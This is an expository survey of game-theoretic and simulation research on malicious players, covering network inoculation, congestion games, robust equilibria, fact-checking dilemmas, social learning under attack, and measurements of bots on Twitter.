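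Moscibroda and colleagues call the gain the fear factor and define it as the inverse of the price of malice. They prove that it can't exceed 48/√π, or about 27, on grids, but their other bounds suggest that the real limit is far lower. The worst selfish equilibrium has a cost of at most 2 per node, and the worst equilibrium with fearful nodes has a cost of at least 0.5 per selfish node, so the gain would be at most fourfold.

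The result depends heavily on the assumption that players inoculate however small the chance that another player is lying. A player that minimised its expected cost would take that chance into account. Suppose that nodes 3 and 6 inoculate and are equally likely to be the liar. Node 4, which either lie would expose, should inoculate only if the chance that one of them is lying exceeds 22%. For node 1, which only node 3 can expose, the threshold is 44%. The result also requires players to know that malicious players exist. An attacker has good reason to hide this, since the selfish nodes in the example incur nearly twice the cost when they suspect nothing. Moscibroda and colleagues expect that players who knew roughly where the malicious nodes were would also cooperate less.

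### Sabotage in traffic

In a congestion game, players such as drivers or data packets choose routes, and the delay on each route grows as more players use it. *Malicious Bayesian Congestion Games* (Gairing, 2008) gives each player a known probability of being malicious. A selfish player tries to minimise its own expected delay, while a malicious one tries to maximise the average delay of the selfish players.

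Such a game may have no equilibrium in which players make definite choices. Suppose two players can each take any of three identical roads, and the second may be malicious. If it is, it takes whichever road the first player takes. At least one road is then always empty, and the first player would do better to move there, but the malicious player would follow. Gairing proved that deciding whether a given game has an equilibrium in definite choices is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently for all large games. Equilibria in which players choose at random do always exist.

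The harm grows roughly in proportion to the expected number of malicious players. If delays rise linearly with traffic, selfish players alone can make the average delay at most 2.5 times the optimum. If all players are equally likely to be malicious and ten are expected to be, Gairing's bounds put the worst case between 12 and 15 times the optimum. That is about 5 to 6 times the worst case with only selfish players, a ratio called the price of malice. Gairing also found games in which the possibility of malice improves the worst equilibrium.

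*The Effect of Malice on Social Optimum in Linear Load Balancing Games* (Chakrabarty, Karande and Sangwan, 2009) describes a similar result from 2007 by Babaioff, Kleinberg and Papadimitriou, who measured the change in selfish drivers' performance per unit of malicious traffic. In some networks, the selfish drivers do better when malicious traffic is present. Extra traffic can't speed up any of them if they all keep their routes, so the benefit has to come from selfish drivers switching routes, which helps only because their original choices were wasteful.

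Chakrabarty and colleagues examined what malice does to a group without selfish drivers. They replaced those drivers with a planner who routes a share 1 − α of the traffic to minimise its total delay, while a malicious player routes the remaining share α to maximise that delay. Their cost of malice is the total delay of the planner's traffic divided by the total delay the same share of traffic would have had at the original optimum.

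One of two parallel roads always takes 1 hour, and the other takes x hours when it carries a share x of all traffic. Without malice, the planner sends half of the traffic down each road, for an average of 0.75 hours. A malicious player who controls a fifth of the traffic sends all of it down the second road. The planner's best reply is still to split its own traffic equally, so the second road carries 0.6 of the total. The planner's drivers now average 0.8 hours, and the cost of malice is 0.8/0.75, or about 1.07.

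Chakrabarty and colleagues prove that this cost is at most 1 + α/2 for any set of parallel roads with linear delays, or 1.1 in the example. They also show that the malicious player on such roads cannot do more damage than it would by routing its traffic as selfish drivers do.

The damage depends heavily on the network's layout. If one extra route runs through every road in turn, the malicious player can send its traffic that way and slow all the roads at once. The damage then grows in proportion to the number of roads.

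### The joker effect

Fear promotes cooperation only among players who can foresee an attack. In *The Joker effect*, Arenas, Camacho and colleagues (2011) found that destructive agents can also promote cooperation through evolution, among players with no memory or foresight. In their version of the public goods game, a cooperator pays 1 to produce r, a defector pays nothing, and all cooperators and defectors in the group share the proceeds equally. A third type, the joker, takes no share and always ends with 0. Each joker does damage d, which the cooperators and defectors in its group share. Players meet in random groups of n, and types that earn more become more common.

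With groups of five, r = 3 and d = 0.4, the three types replace one another in a cycle:

- Among cooperators, a defector does better because it saves the cost of 1, so defectors spread.
- Among defectors, nobody produces anything. A joker ends with 0, but its damage leaves the defectors below 0, so jokers spread.
- Among jokers, a lone cooperator produces 3, pays 1 and suffers 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 in damage. It ends with 0.4, which beats 0, so cooperators spread again.

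The last step requires r to exceed 1 + d(n − 1), which is 2.6 here. With d = 0.6 the threshold would be 3.4, and jokers would eventually take over. With d = 0 jokers would do no damage, and defectors would dominate. The cycle therefore requires jokers to do some damage, but not too much. It also survives a small rate of random switching between types, though above about 1% the population typically settles into a constant mixture. A follow-up, *Stability and robustness analysis of cooperation cycles driven by destructive agents* (2012), examines finite populations under several selection rules and describes the cycles as robust.

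This is weaker evidence that malice helps than it may seem. Cooperators are common only in short bursts, and Arenas and colleagues track how many players cooperate, not how much players earn over the whole cycle, which includes long spells of defection and destruction. The jokers are also unusual attackers because they switch to cooperation when it earns more. An agent that wants the group to fail would keep attacking anyway, and if the jokers did the same, the third step would not remove them.

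### Strategies that withstand coalitions and saboteurs

Another approach is to look for strategies that protect the other players from malicious ones. *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2006) defines two relevant properties. A set of strategies, one for each player, is k-resilient if no coalition of up to k players can deviate in a way that makes any of its members better off. It is t-immune if no deviation by up to t players makes any of the others worse off. A Nash equilibrium is always 1-resilient, but it need not be 1-immune.

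*Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, a set of slides on this work, gives the example of a group of bargainers. If all of them stay at the table, each gets 2. Anyone who goes home gets 1, and anyone who stays after another has left gets 0. No coalition gains by leaving, but a single player who leaves for no good reason reduces the payoff of everyone who stays from 2 to 0.

Full contribution also fails to be even 1-immune in the four-player public goods game with a multiplier of 4.8. No coalition gains by withholding, but a single malicious player can still withhold at the others' expense. With the usual multiplier of 1.6, universal withholding is immune to any number of deviators, because a player who deviates can only contribute, which helps the others. A strategy may therefore be immune only because it produces no gains from cooperation that a malicious player could destroy.

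Abraham and colleagues combine the two properties. In a (k,t)-robust equilibrium, no coalition of up to k players can gain by deviating, no matter what up to t other players do, and those t players can't harm the rest. They treat the t players as having unexpected goals, which covers malice, faults and unusual generosity.

They show that such equilibria exist for secret sharing, in which each of n players holds a piece of a secret and any m pieces reveal it. A selfish player wants to collect the others' pieces without sending its own. In their solution, a trusted mediator deals new pieces in every round, but these contain the real secret only with probability α and are otherwise worthless. Players can't tell whether the pieces are real before sending them, and the game ends if anyone holds back. Suppose a player gets 1 if everyone learns the secret, 3 if it alone learns it, and 0 if nobody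 does. Holding back then yields 3α on average, so players have no reason to do it if α is at most a third. Abraham and colleagues then replace the mediator with a joint computation by the players.

Malicious players may send false pieces, so the group needs extra pieces to correct the errors. If there are 11 players and any four pieces reveal the secret, the scheme can withstand two malicious players and one selfish player who deviates.

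### Why cooperation can't be free of regret

In secret sharing, players' utility depends only on who learns the secret, so sending messages doesn't reduce it. Wong, Clement and colleagues (2011) showed in *Regret Freedom Isn't Free* that if communication reduces utility at all, the only (k,t)-robust equilibria are trivial ones in which nobody expects to gain anything.

The proof starts from the fact that some node has to send the first message for a service to do anything useful. If the node that receives it has crashed, which is possible, the sender has wasted its effort. It can't prove that it sent the message, so it would have been better off staying silent. A robust strategy has to be the best choice whatever the Byzantine nodes do, and sending isn't the best choice when the receiver has crashed. Wong and colleagues compare this to car insurance. A buyer whose car is never stolen has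 wasted the premium, and no single decision about insurance can be right in hindsight both for people whose cars are stolen and for everyone else.

More information about the Byzantine nodes helps the rational nodes surprisingly little. If the rational nodes know which nodes are Byzantine but not how those nodes will behave, they must refuse all contact with them. Even this fails if a Byzantine node might reward contact by more than the cost of a message, because refusing could then be a mistake. If the rational nodes know how the Byzantine nodes will behave but not which ones they are, there is still no useful equilibrium when the Byzantine nodes simply crash at the start.

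*SoK* (Azouvi and Hicks, 2019), a survey of game theory in cryptocurrency research, notes that designers in that field often treat communication as free, which avoids the impossibility result. Wong and colleagues instead drop the no-regret requirement. A node can prepare for the worst case, as in the fear model, or assign probabilities to different kinds of Byzantine behaviour and maximise its expected payoff.

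They test the worst-case approach on a game in which each node decides in every round whether to contribute to each of the others. Sending and receiving a contribution each cost γ, and a node receives a benefit b if at least q others contribute to it. Under their strategy, a node contributes to every node that has never refused it, and stops contributing altogether once more than t nodes have refused it. With 11 nodes, t = 3, q = 7 and each round worth 0.9 times as much as the one before, the strategy is an equilibrium if b is at least about 22.3γ. Full participation costs 20γ per round, so the extra benefit needed is small, about 2.3γ.

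As in the backup service, a selfish node that plans for the worst case won't skip even one recipient. If three Byzantine nodes have already refused the same recipient, the selfish node's refusal would be the fourth. The recipient would then stop contributing to everyone, and within two rounds all the other nodes would stop too. But the same rule makes cooperation fragile if the designers have underestimated t, because four malicious nodes that refuse everyone would also end it.

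### Choosing among offers when some are false

Most of this work studies how much harm malicious players can do in a given game. In *Byzantine Game Theory*, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2025) ask how someone who has to rely on players' claims should choose among the players, knowing how many claims are false but not which. In their opening puzzle, four boxes are labelled 8, 7, 5 and 4. Three contain the stated amount and one is empty. You may open one box, and an adversary who knows your method of choosing decides which box is empty.

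Choosing any box with certainty earns nothing, because the adversary will empty it. Tossing a coin between the first two guarantees 3.5 on average. You can do better by choosing each box with a probability inversely proportional to its label, so that the adversary gains equally from emptying any of them. This guarantees an average of 3.73 with the first two boxes, 4.27 with the first three, and only 4.18 with all four, because including the 4 takes too much probability away from better boxes. The best method is to ignore the last box and open the 8 with probability 27%, the 7 with probability 31% and the 5 with probability 43%.

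Among the offers worth considering, the chooser should therefore accept the most attractive one least often, because the adversary would most like that one to be false. With a single liar, the chooser still loses nearly half of the 8 that would be available if every label were true.

Constantinescu and Wattenhofer extend the solution to any number of boxes, false labels and choices, with an algorithm whose running time is proportional to the number of boxes. Their examples include an auctioneer worried that some winning bidders won't pay, and a university choosing a chess team from applicants who may have invented their ratings. Someone who opens more boxes than there are false labels can guarantee some payoff by choosing the boxes with the highest labels, but choosing at random can guarantee a higher average payoff.

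The method works only if the adversary must fix its choices before the draw. If it can see which box the chooser has picked and then empty that box, the chooser gets nothing, whatever the method of picking. The chooser also needs a good estimate of the number of liars. The model covers only a single decision, in which a box's label is the only evidence about it.

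## False news as a game among learning agents

People who come across a false story on social media can check it, share it or ignore it, and they can often see what others have done. Researchers have modelled this situation in two ways. In one, sharing falsehoods benefits the sharer but harms the group, which makes it a social dilemma. In the other, everyone wants the truth, but people who copy their neighbours don't reveal their own evidence. This information problem can arise even if nobody gains from a falsehood.

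To see the dilemma, suppose that ten users each post one story. A true story earns its poster 1 in attention and a false one earns 2, but every false story takes 0.2 from each of the ten users, because some of them act on it. A user who switches from a true story to a false one gains 0.8, while the other nine lose 1.8 in total. Each user ends with 1 if all ten post true stories, but with 0 if all ten post false ones.

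In the information problem, a user's reward for being right does not depend on what others do. Users can still all end up wrong, and a larger reward for accuracy may not help because they are already trying to be accurate. An attacker can exploit the dilemma by raising the reward for spreading falsehoods. In the information problem, the attacker can instead plant false evidence where many users will copy it.

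### Fact-checking as a public good

Checking a story takes one person's time, but everyone can use the result. *Incentivizing the Dissemination of Truth Versus Fake News in Social Networks* (2018) therefore treats truth as a public good. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) compares the search for truth to the volunteer's dilemma, a game in which the whole group benefits if at least one player makes a sacrifice.

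Suppose that knowing the truth is worth 1 to each player and checking reduces a player's payoff by 0.2. A player should check if nobody else will, because a payoff of 0.8 is better than 0, but should wait if somebody else will. Like Chicken, this is a dilemma driven by greed alone. If all players behave alike, in equilibrium each checks at random, just often enough that the chance of nobody else checking is 0.2, which makes checking and waiting equally good.

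| Players | Chance that a given player checks | Chance that nobody checks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 20% |

In theory, a larger audience makes each person less likely to check a story and the story more likely to go unchecked. According to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks*, experiments find that people do check less in larger groups, but typically not so much less that the story is more likely to go unchecked.

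A malicious player can exploit this game simply by announcing that it has checked a false story and found it true. The others then skip the check, saving 0.2, and believe the story, much as the nodes in the virus game relied on a neighbour that only pretended to be inoculated. In the model in *Truth, Lies, and Social Ties* (2024), players who can check a story always do so if it surprises them given their view of the world, so an attacker would do better to choose a falsehood they already half believe.

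### When false posts pay twice as much

Jones, Pauls and Fu (2022), in *Spatial Games of Fake News*, leave aside the question of who volunteers. They assume that a fixed share of users are trained fact-checkers who never change their behaviour. All other users share either true or false news, and their payoff depends on whom they meet:

| | Meets a sharer of true news | Meets a sharer of false news | Meets a fact-checker |
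|---|---|---|---|
| Sharer of true news | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sharer of false news | 0 | 2 | −4 |

Users then copy one of their neighbours instead of working out a best reply. They pick each neighbour with a probability proportional to e^(0.5 × payoff), so they are about 2.7 times as likely to copy a neighbour with a payoff of 2 as one with a payoff of 0.

Jones and colleagues call this a coordination game, and it is not strictly a social dilemma. Someone who shares false news among truthful neighbours gets 0 instead of 1, so an agent does worse by defecting alone. Without fact-checkers, the sharers get 2 each when they all spread falsehoods, which is more than they get when they all spread the truth. The game becomes a dilemma only if one counts the harm to people who believe the stories, which the payoffs leave out.

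Suppose that anyone can meet anyone, that a share p of users are fact-checkers, and that the other users start out evenly divided between sharing true and false news. Sharers of true news earn (1 + p)/2 on average, and sharers of false news earn 1 − 5p. Sharers of true news earn more if p is above 1/11, or about 9%, and true news then spreads and prevails. Lowering the penalty from 4 to 1 raises this threshold to 20%.

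Bots that always post false news raise the threshold, because no penalty deters them and they reward the people who share falsehoods with them. If bots are a share m of the population and the remaining users again start out evenly divided, the share of fact-checkers p must exceed (1 + 3m)/11. With 10% bots, about 12% of the population must be fact-checkers for everyone except the bots to end up sharing true news.

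Jones and colleagues found much higher thresholds when users met only their neighbours on a network. True news prevailed once fact-checkers made up about 23.5% of users on a square grid of 900, 20% on a network of the same size with some long-distance links, and 27.5% on a real Twitter network of about 400,000 accounts. The thresholds were higher because some neighbourhoods have no fact-checkers by chance. False news can spread there and form an echo chamber, whose inner members meet only one another and earn 2 each time. In the longest simulations, echo chambers formed within 100 steps and then barely changed for over a million steps.

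This is a reason for caution about models without networks. *Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026), for example, models a game between regulators, AI companies and users. It assumes a well-mixed population and acknowledges this as a limitation.

On the Twitter network, Jones and colleagues report that placing fact-checkers at the best-connected accounts achieves the same success with as few as a fifth of the fact-checkers. However, fact-checkers in the model don't pass on news, so putting them at the hubs splits the remaining users into isolated individuals and pairs. Users with nobody to copy keep their initial behaviour, and true news then held a majority in about half of the runs at almost any number of fact-checkers, which is roughly what the random starting mix would produce by itself. Jones and colleagues also say they chose the payoffs fairly arbitrarily,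 so the comparison between networks is more informative than any single threshold.

### Trust as a shared resource

Malhotra (2026), in *Modeling Misinformation as a Commons Problem*, includes the harm to the public by treating trust as a shared stock, like the fish in a lake. Trust T lies between 0 and 1 and changes at the rate

α × g × (1 − T) − β × m × T

where g is the average attention that users give to credible news, m is the average attention they give to misinformation, α is the strength of repair and β is the strength of harm. When trust is low, credible news takes more effort to process, so users give it less attention, which lowers trust further.

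If all users have the same leaning towards misinformation, η, and one ignores local differences and a small technical constant, the rate simplifies to T(1 − T) × [α(1 − η) − βη]. Trust then grows if α(1 − η) is greater than βη and collapses if it is smaller. For example, if harm is twice as strong as repair, trust survives only if η is below one third.

As in a social dilemma, the damage in this model is shared, because each user's attention affects a resource that all users need. But the users follow a fixed rule instead of choosing whether to cooperate or defect for a reward. In the full simulation, they also imitate one another's leanings and can replace dissimilar contacts with similar ones. A temporary surge of misinformation pushed this population towards a state of low trust that tended to sustain itself, which suggests that an attacker might not have to keep up the attack. Malhotra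 also found that the balance of repair and harm mainly determines the level of trust, while the preference for similar contacts determines whether users split into camps. A remedy for low trust may therefore do little to prevent the split, and vice versa.

False information can also undermine cooperation in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. In Meng, Broom and Li's *Impact of misinformation in the evolution of collective cooperation* (2023), players on a grid move to whichever empty site looks most profitable and then copy their most successful neighbour. In one area, defectors look like cooperators to anyone thinking of moving there. Players crowd into the area and keep moving, looking for cooperators who don't exist, so stable groups of cooperators usually don't form.

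On a square grid, however, misinformation slightly raises cooperation when the temptation to defect is weak, with a payoff below 1.3 for exploiting a cooperator, compared with 1 for mutual cooperation. Some defectors leave the edge of a cooperative group for what looks like a better site, find themselves among other defectors and move again. They end up with a lower payoff than a cooperative neighbour and start to copy that neighbour.

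### Publishers that adapt to their readers

None of these models includes a publisher that decides what to print. *The distorting effects of producer strategies* (Stewart, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) studies a repeated game in which a news site publishes a true or false story and a reader decides whether to engage with it. The reader gains from engaging with true stories and loses from engaging with false ones. A misinformation site gains only when the reader engages with a false story, so it publishes true ones only to draw the reader into engaging with later false ones. Such a site is malicious if its owner wants readers misled, whereas a clickbait site, which earns the same from either kind of story, is selfish but not malicious.

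The site chooses the probability that its next story is true based on whether the last one was true and how many readers engaged with it. Suppose a site has one reader, and prints a false story each time the reader engages and a true one each time the reader ignores a story. Its share of false stories then equals the share of stories the reader engages with, whatever the reader's strategy. A reader who gains 1 from a true story and loses 1 from a false one, but can't tell them apart, does best to engage with a quarter of the stories. A quarter of those will be false, but the reader still comes out slightly ahead of where they would be if they gave up on the site.

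The same strategy can make readers look as if they prefer falsehoods. Suppose this reader engages with 80% of stories in half of the weeks and 20% in the other half, still without telling true from false. In the busy weeks 80% of the stories are false, and in the quiet weeks 20% are. Overall, the reader engages with 68% of the false stories and 32% of the true ones.

Stewart and colleagues tested 100 million randomly chosen site strategies of this responsive kind against inattentive readers who gradually adjusted their behaviour to get more true stories. All the most successful misinformation strategies printed more falsehoods as engagement rose, and 72% of them increased false output at least as fast as in the example above. Highly attentive readers engaged more with true stories. True stories therefore win out in this game when readers can often judge a story for themselves, but wanting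 accuracy is not enough. The advantage of false stories shrinks when a site can't tailor its output to small groups of readers.

In terms of the two structures, the readers have an information problem rather than a dilemma with one another, and the site is an attacker that learns to exploit that problem.

Stewart and colleagues also surveyed 511 people from the general population and 119 Twitter users who had shared links to misinformation sites. When asked which headlines they would click on or share, both groups strongly preferred those they thought were accurate. The researchers then compared 20,000 accuracy ratings of 1,000 headlines with the headlines' engagement on Facebook. On mainstream sites, headlines that people rated as more accurate got more engagement, but on misinformation sites they got less. The model predicts this pattern, but a correlation across headlines doesn't establish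 that the sites adjusted their output to engagement, and the raters may have judged headlines differently from the sites' own followers.

In a model by Kranton and McAdams (2023), competition from publishers that can produce only false stories may start a downward spiral in the quality of other news, or may lead other publishers to invest more in accuracy. Readers' ability to discern the truth stays limited even if each follows infinitely many others.

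### How copying hides evidence

Economists call it social learning when agents form a judgement from their own evidence and the visible choices of their neighbours. In *Fake News in Social Networks*, Aymanns, Foerster and Georg (2017) trace one branch of the theory to two 1992 papers in which people act one after another, each seeing a private signal and the earlier choices.

Suppose users judge a false claim in turn, each with a private signal that is right 70% of the time. The first user follows their signal. The second does too, even if their signal conflicts with the first user's choice, since the evidence is then evenly balanced. If the first two agree, the third should copy them even against their own signal, because two signals outweigh one. The third user's choice therefore reveals nothing about their signal, so the fourth user has the same reason to copy, as does everyone after them,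 which is called herding.

The first two users are both wrong 9% of the time and both right 49% of the time. Otherwise their choices cancel out, and the third user is in the same position as the first. The group therefore settles on the wrong answer with probability 0.09/(0.09 + 0.49), or about 16%, however large it is. A simple majority among 100 private signals would almost never be wrong. All users want the truth and reason correctly, but they reveal only their choices, which soon stop depending on their private signals.

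One bot that endorses the claim before anyone else raises the group's chance of failure from 16% to 41% if nobody suspects it. If two bots go first, failure is certain, because the first real user sees two endorsements and ignores any contrary signal.

Copying is partly like free-riding on a fact-checker. A user who followed their own signal instead would give later users new evidence but would be wrong more often, and has no reason to accept that loss. With copying, however, no user gains when the group is wrong.

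### Training agents to judge a claim

The calculation above tells each agent exactly how to reason. Aymanns and colleagues instead let agents find their own policies through reinforcement learning. Each game has ten agents on a network and a single claim, which is true (1) or false (0) with equal probability, and proceeds as follows:

1. Each agent receives one private signal, a random number drawn from a bell curve with variance 1. The average is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false.
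2. In each of 20 steps, every agent either endorses or opposes the claim. It knows its own signal and sees what it and its neighbours did in the previous step.
3. An agent earns 1 for every step in which it endorses a true claim or opposes a false one, and 0 otherwise. It learns nothing about these rewards until the game is over.

The agents use deep Q-networks, like the players in Gathering, but these networks are also recurrent. They carry a memory from one step to the next, so an agent can consider who changed their mind and when. The discount factor γ is 0.95, and during training the agents act at random 5% of the time. After 50,000 games, the researchers fixed the policies and measured accuracy, the share of agents that chose correctly.

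An agent that uses only its own signal should endorse the claim if the signal is above 0.5, and will be right 69% of the time. If all ten agents could pool their signals, they would be right 94% of the time. The trained agents started near 69% and approached 94% as they watched one another. When every agent could see all the others, they came within 10% of the best possible accuracy after one step. When they were connected in a ring and each saw only one neighbour, they took about 12 steps to get that close, although the ring ended up slightly more accurate than the other networks.

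The attacker then biases one agent's signal by 3 in the wrong direction, so for a false claim that signal averages 3 instead of 0. Even if the ten agents could pool their signals perfectly, but did not suspect the attack, their accuracy would fall from 94% to 74%, which is only slightly better than if each had acted alone. In one simulated game, seven of the ten agents started out correct, but all ten ended up endorsing a false claim.

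Aymanns and colleagues averaged the loss of accuracy over the 20 steps. On a scale-free network, in which a few agents have many connections, an attack lowered the accuracy of unprepared agents by 7 to 20 percentage points, depending on the target. On a star network, in which the agents are connected only through a central one, the loss was 10 to 40 points, and attacking the central agent did the most damage. Attacking an agent with a weak private signal was about twice as effective as attacking at random.

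The researchers also trained agents in games where an attacker biased a random agent's signal. An attack then lowered performance by between 0 and 12 points. Aymanns and colleagues suggest that these agents learned to be more careful about their neighbours' actions and probably also gave less weight to their own signals. As with the fear factor in the virus game, knowing that attackers exist helps. The mechanism differs, though, because these agents get better at judging evidence and have no selfish behaviour to correct. Agents that discount honest neighbours presumably also learn less from them.

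In a later version of the paper, Aymanns, Foerster and colleagues (2022) found that attacks do more damage when they spread disinformation over several agents than when they concentrate it on fewer. The signals in the 2017 draft may explain why. For a false claim, an honest agent's signal points the wrong way 31% of the time. Biasing one agent's signal by 3 raises this to 99%, which adds 0.7 wrong opinions on average. Biasing three agents' signals by 1 each raises it to 69% for each agent, which adds 1.1. Neighbours see only whether an agent endorses the claim, so any bias beyond what is needed to make the agent endorse it has no further effect on them.

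The 2022 version also found that fake news spreads less easily in balanced networks than in clustered ones, and that well-connected people are better targets. An experiment with human subjects tested some of the model's predictions and supported them. The experiment is the best evidence that the results are not just an artifact of Q-learning, but it does not validate the sizes of the losses in the 2017 simulations.

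### Agents that talk more than they listen

The agents in these simulations see only yes-or-no choices. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and ParandehGheibi (2009), in *Spread of Misinformation in Social Networks*, let agents exchange numerical beliefs and assume that the truth is the average of everyone's initial belief. When two regular agents meet, both adopt the average of their two beliefs, so a society of regular agents eventually agrees on the truth. A forceful agent can instead influence the other without changing its own belief:

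listener's new belief = ε × its old belief + (1 − ε) × the forceful agent's belief

where ε is at most one half. If ε is 0.1 and a listener at 0 meets a forceful agent at 10, the listener moves to 9. Nobody in the model receives a payoff, so it has no social dilemma, only an information problem.

Acemoglu and colleagues assume that even forceful agents listen occasionally, so everyone still reaches a consensus, but it may be far from the truth. For example, if there are only two agents, one regular and one forceful, with ε again at 0.1, and the forceful one listens in a tenth of their meetings, the regular agent's initial belief has an expected weight of about 5% in the consensus, instead of the 50% it should have.

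In a well-connected network, the damage from a fixed number of forceful agents disappears as the society grows, as long as none of them can reach a large part of it directly. These agents hear from the rest of society, which moderates their views before they spread far. The damage can be large when the network consists of clusters with few links between them, because a forceful agent then hears mostly its own opinion, repeated by people it has already influenced.

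This fits with what Aymanns and colleagues and Jones and colleagues found about clusters, even though agents learn differently in the three models. But Acemoglu and colleagues exclude agents who know the truth and try to convince others of something else. They also note that opinions never settle if several forceful agents never listen.

### Misleading a network while following its rules

In *Deception in Social Learning* (2021), Ntemos, Bordignon and colleagues consider agents that choose between two hypotheses and receive new evidence each round. Each agent updates its belief by Bayes' rule, which states how strongly an observation should count for one hypothesis over the other. It then shares the result with its neighbours and combines their beliefs with its own. A malicious agent, which may want to avoid standing out, follows the same procedure but uses false probabilities to interpret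 its observations.

The whole network becomes certain of the wrong hypothesis if the malicious agents' distortion outweighs the honest agents' evidence, weighting each agent by its influence on the network. If the honest evidence is stronger, every agent becomes certain of the truth, even those next to an attacker.

Suppose ten agents have equal influence and each observation points to the truth 70% of the time, so it should count as odds of 7 to 3. The tenth agent is malicious and doesn't know the truth either, but it knows that its observations are usually right, so it treats each one as evidence for the opposite conclusion. To outweigh the nine honest agents, it must treat each observation as more than nine times as strong on a logarithmic scale, which means odds of over 2,050 to 1.

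Ntemos and colleagues prove that one such adversary can mislead the network whichever hypothesis is true, if its observations are informative and it knows how strong the honest agents' combined evidence is. An adversary with uninformative observations can't do this for both hypotheses, because it can't tell which one is false.

The attacker blends in only in that it sends the right kind of message at the right time. The proof assumes that nobody is looking for attackers, but an agent that repeatedly reports odds of 2,050 to 1 while its neighbours report 7 to 3 should be easy to notice. If the honest agents could limit each neighbour's evidence to 7 to 3, this attacker would cancel out just one honest agent. The obvious next step is to weight neighbours by how reliable they seem, which requires a way to estimate reliability.

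### Voters, zealots and bots

In an election, people may try to judge what others will do instead of whether a claim is true. In *Information gerrymandering and undemocratic decisions*, Stewart, Mosleh and colleagues (2019) designed a voter game with two parties and a network that determines whose voting intentions each player can see. Players have an incentive both to vote for their own party and to reach agreement. The layout of the network can sway the result even if the parties are the same size and all players have equal influence.

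In a simplified version, nine yellow and nine blue voters form three groups of six, and each voter sees only their own group. Two groups have four yellow voters and two blue, while the third has one yellow and five blue. If everyone goes along with their group's majority, four blue voters switch and only one yellow voter does. Yellow wins by 12 to 6, although support was equal at the start and nobody received a false message.

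Strategically placed zealots or bots, which never change their position, can strengthen this effect. If each group instead has three voters from each party, one yellow bot makes yellow look like the majority in its group, and the group's three blue voters switch. Three bots, one in each group, can therefore win over all nine blue voters without telling them anything false about the issue itself. Experiments with people confirmed the effect of the network's layout.

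The voter game combines both structures. Voters have an information problem because they mistake their part of the network for the whole, while the parties face a social dilemma. One party can gain by manipulating the flow of information, but if several do so, the group "loses its ability to reach consensus and remains trapped in deadlock", according to the researchers quoted in the University of Houston's *How Do Social Networks Shape Political Decision-Making?*

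### Small networks and fixed attackers

In a network of ten agents, one target is a tenth of the population, a far larger share than a single account on a large platform, so the losses of 7 to 20 points can't be carried over to real campaigns. Acemoglu and colleagues' result for large, well-connected societies suggests that the effect of a few attackers could be close to zero, but real networks are clustered, and an attacker who can get accounts cheaply can add more as the network grows.

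Training also gives the agents feedback that readers rarely get. Each agent plays 50,000 games and is scored against the truth after every one. Someone who shares a false story may never find out that it was false, and may get plenty of approval for sharing it. The 2017 draft acknowledges that real people may care more about confirming their beliefs than about the truth. If so, they face the sharing dilemma, where practice could make them better at spreading falsehoods.

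In most of these models the network is fixed, and claims travel only along its links. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026), agents built on language models can also turn a claim they heard from a neighbour into an article, which agents elsewhere may find through a web search. A cluster with few links to the outside then no longer stops a claim from spreading, and an honest agent that believes the claim can be the one that republishes it.

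The fixed attacker is probably the most serious simplification. In the 2017 simulations, it biases the signal of an honest agent, which, unlike a bot, can still change its mind when its neighbours disagree. The attacker also doesn't learn to counter the agents' defences, so they prepare for only one kind of attack. In *Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Fake News Detection*, Wu, McAreavey and colleagues similarly criticise systems that learn to detect fake news but ignore the changing and adversarial environment of social networks.

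A signal biased by 3 often looks suspicious because it averages 3 for a false claim, while honest signals average 1 for a true one. If the attacker reduces the bias to 1, the target of a false claim receives the same kind of signal that an honest agent would receive if the claim were true. Agents that have learned to distrust extreme signals would get no warning, and the attacker could also use the smaller bias to target three of them.

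## What bots do on real platforms

In a model, the researcher decides how many bots there are, what they post and how readers react. Investigators studying a real platform have to measure each of these separately, because knowing one isn't enough to work out the others. A network of 200,000 bots may have almost no readers, while a few accounts with large followings can get thousands of people discussing a false story without changing anyone's opinion.

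### Two studies of Twitter

Two large studies of Twitter (now X) appeared in 2018 and seem to disagree about how much bots matter. *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots*, by Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues, covers 14 million tweets that linked to 400,000 articles over ten months in 2016 and 2017. Their software classed 6% of sampled accounts as likely bots, and these accounts posted 31% of the tweets that linked to low-credibility sites. The bots were especially active in the first moments after an article appeared and often addressed people with many followers. People reposted articles from bots almost as much as those from other people.

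In *The spread of true and false news online*, Vosoughi, Roy and Aral tracked about 126,000 fact-checked stories from 2006 to 2017. False stories were 70% more likely to be retweeted than true ones. Bots sped up the spread of both equally, and false stories still spread further after the researchers removed bots from the data. They concluded that people, not bots, are the reason false news spreads further than true news.

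Both findings can be right because the studies addressed different questions. Shao and colleagues measured how much of the traffic came from bots, while Vosoughi and colleagues asked whether bots explain why false stories spread more than true ones. For example, if people share a typical true story 100 times and a typical false one 170 times, and bots add 50% to each, the totals rise to 150 and 255. Bots then produce a third of all sharing, but the false story is still shared 70% more than the true one.

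The samples also differ. Shao and colleagues included any article from a suspect site, whereas Vosoughi and colleagues included only stories that a fact-checker had chosen to check. Fact-checkers tend to pick stories that are already spreading, so the second sample probably leaves out many articles that hardly anyone except bots shared.

The timing that Shao and colleagues observed matters if people copy each other, because the earliest endorsements of a story then have the most influence. But neither study measured whether people believed what they shared.

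### Why every count of bots is uncertain

Estimates of how common bots are vary widely. Varol, Ferrara and colleagues (2017) estimated in *Online Human-Bot Interactions* that 9% to 15% of active Twitter accounts were bots. Twitter told investors for years that false or spam accounts made up less than 5% of the daily users it could show advertisements to. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026) cites a figure of roughly 25% from another study, but that is a share of activity rather than accounts, and a few bots posting all day can produce a lot of activity.

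Two researchers who count the same thing can still get very different answers, because bots are a minority and detection software makes mistakes. If 50,000 of a million accounts are bots, and the software catches 90% of them but also flags 10% of the humans, it flags 45,000 bots and 95,000 humans. Bots then appear to make up 14% of accounts, when the true share is 5%, and more than two thirds of the flagged accounts belong to people.

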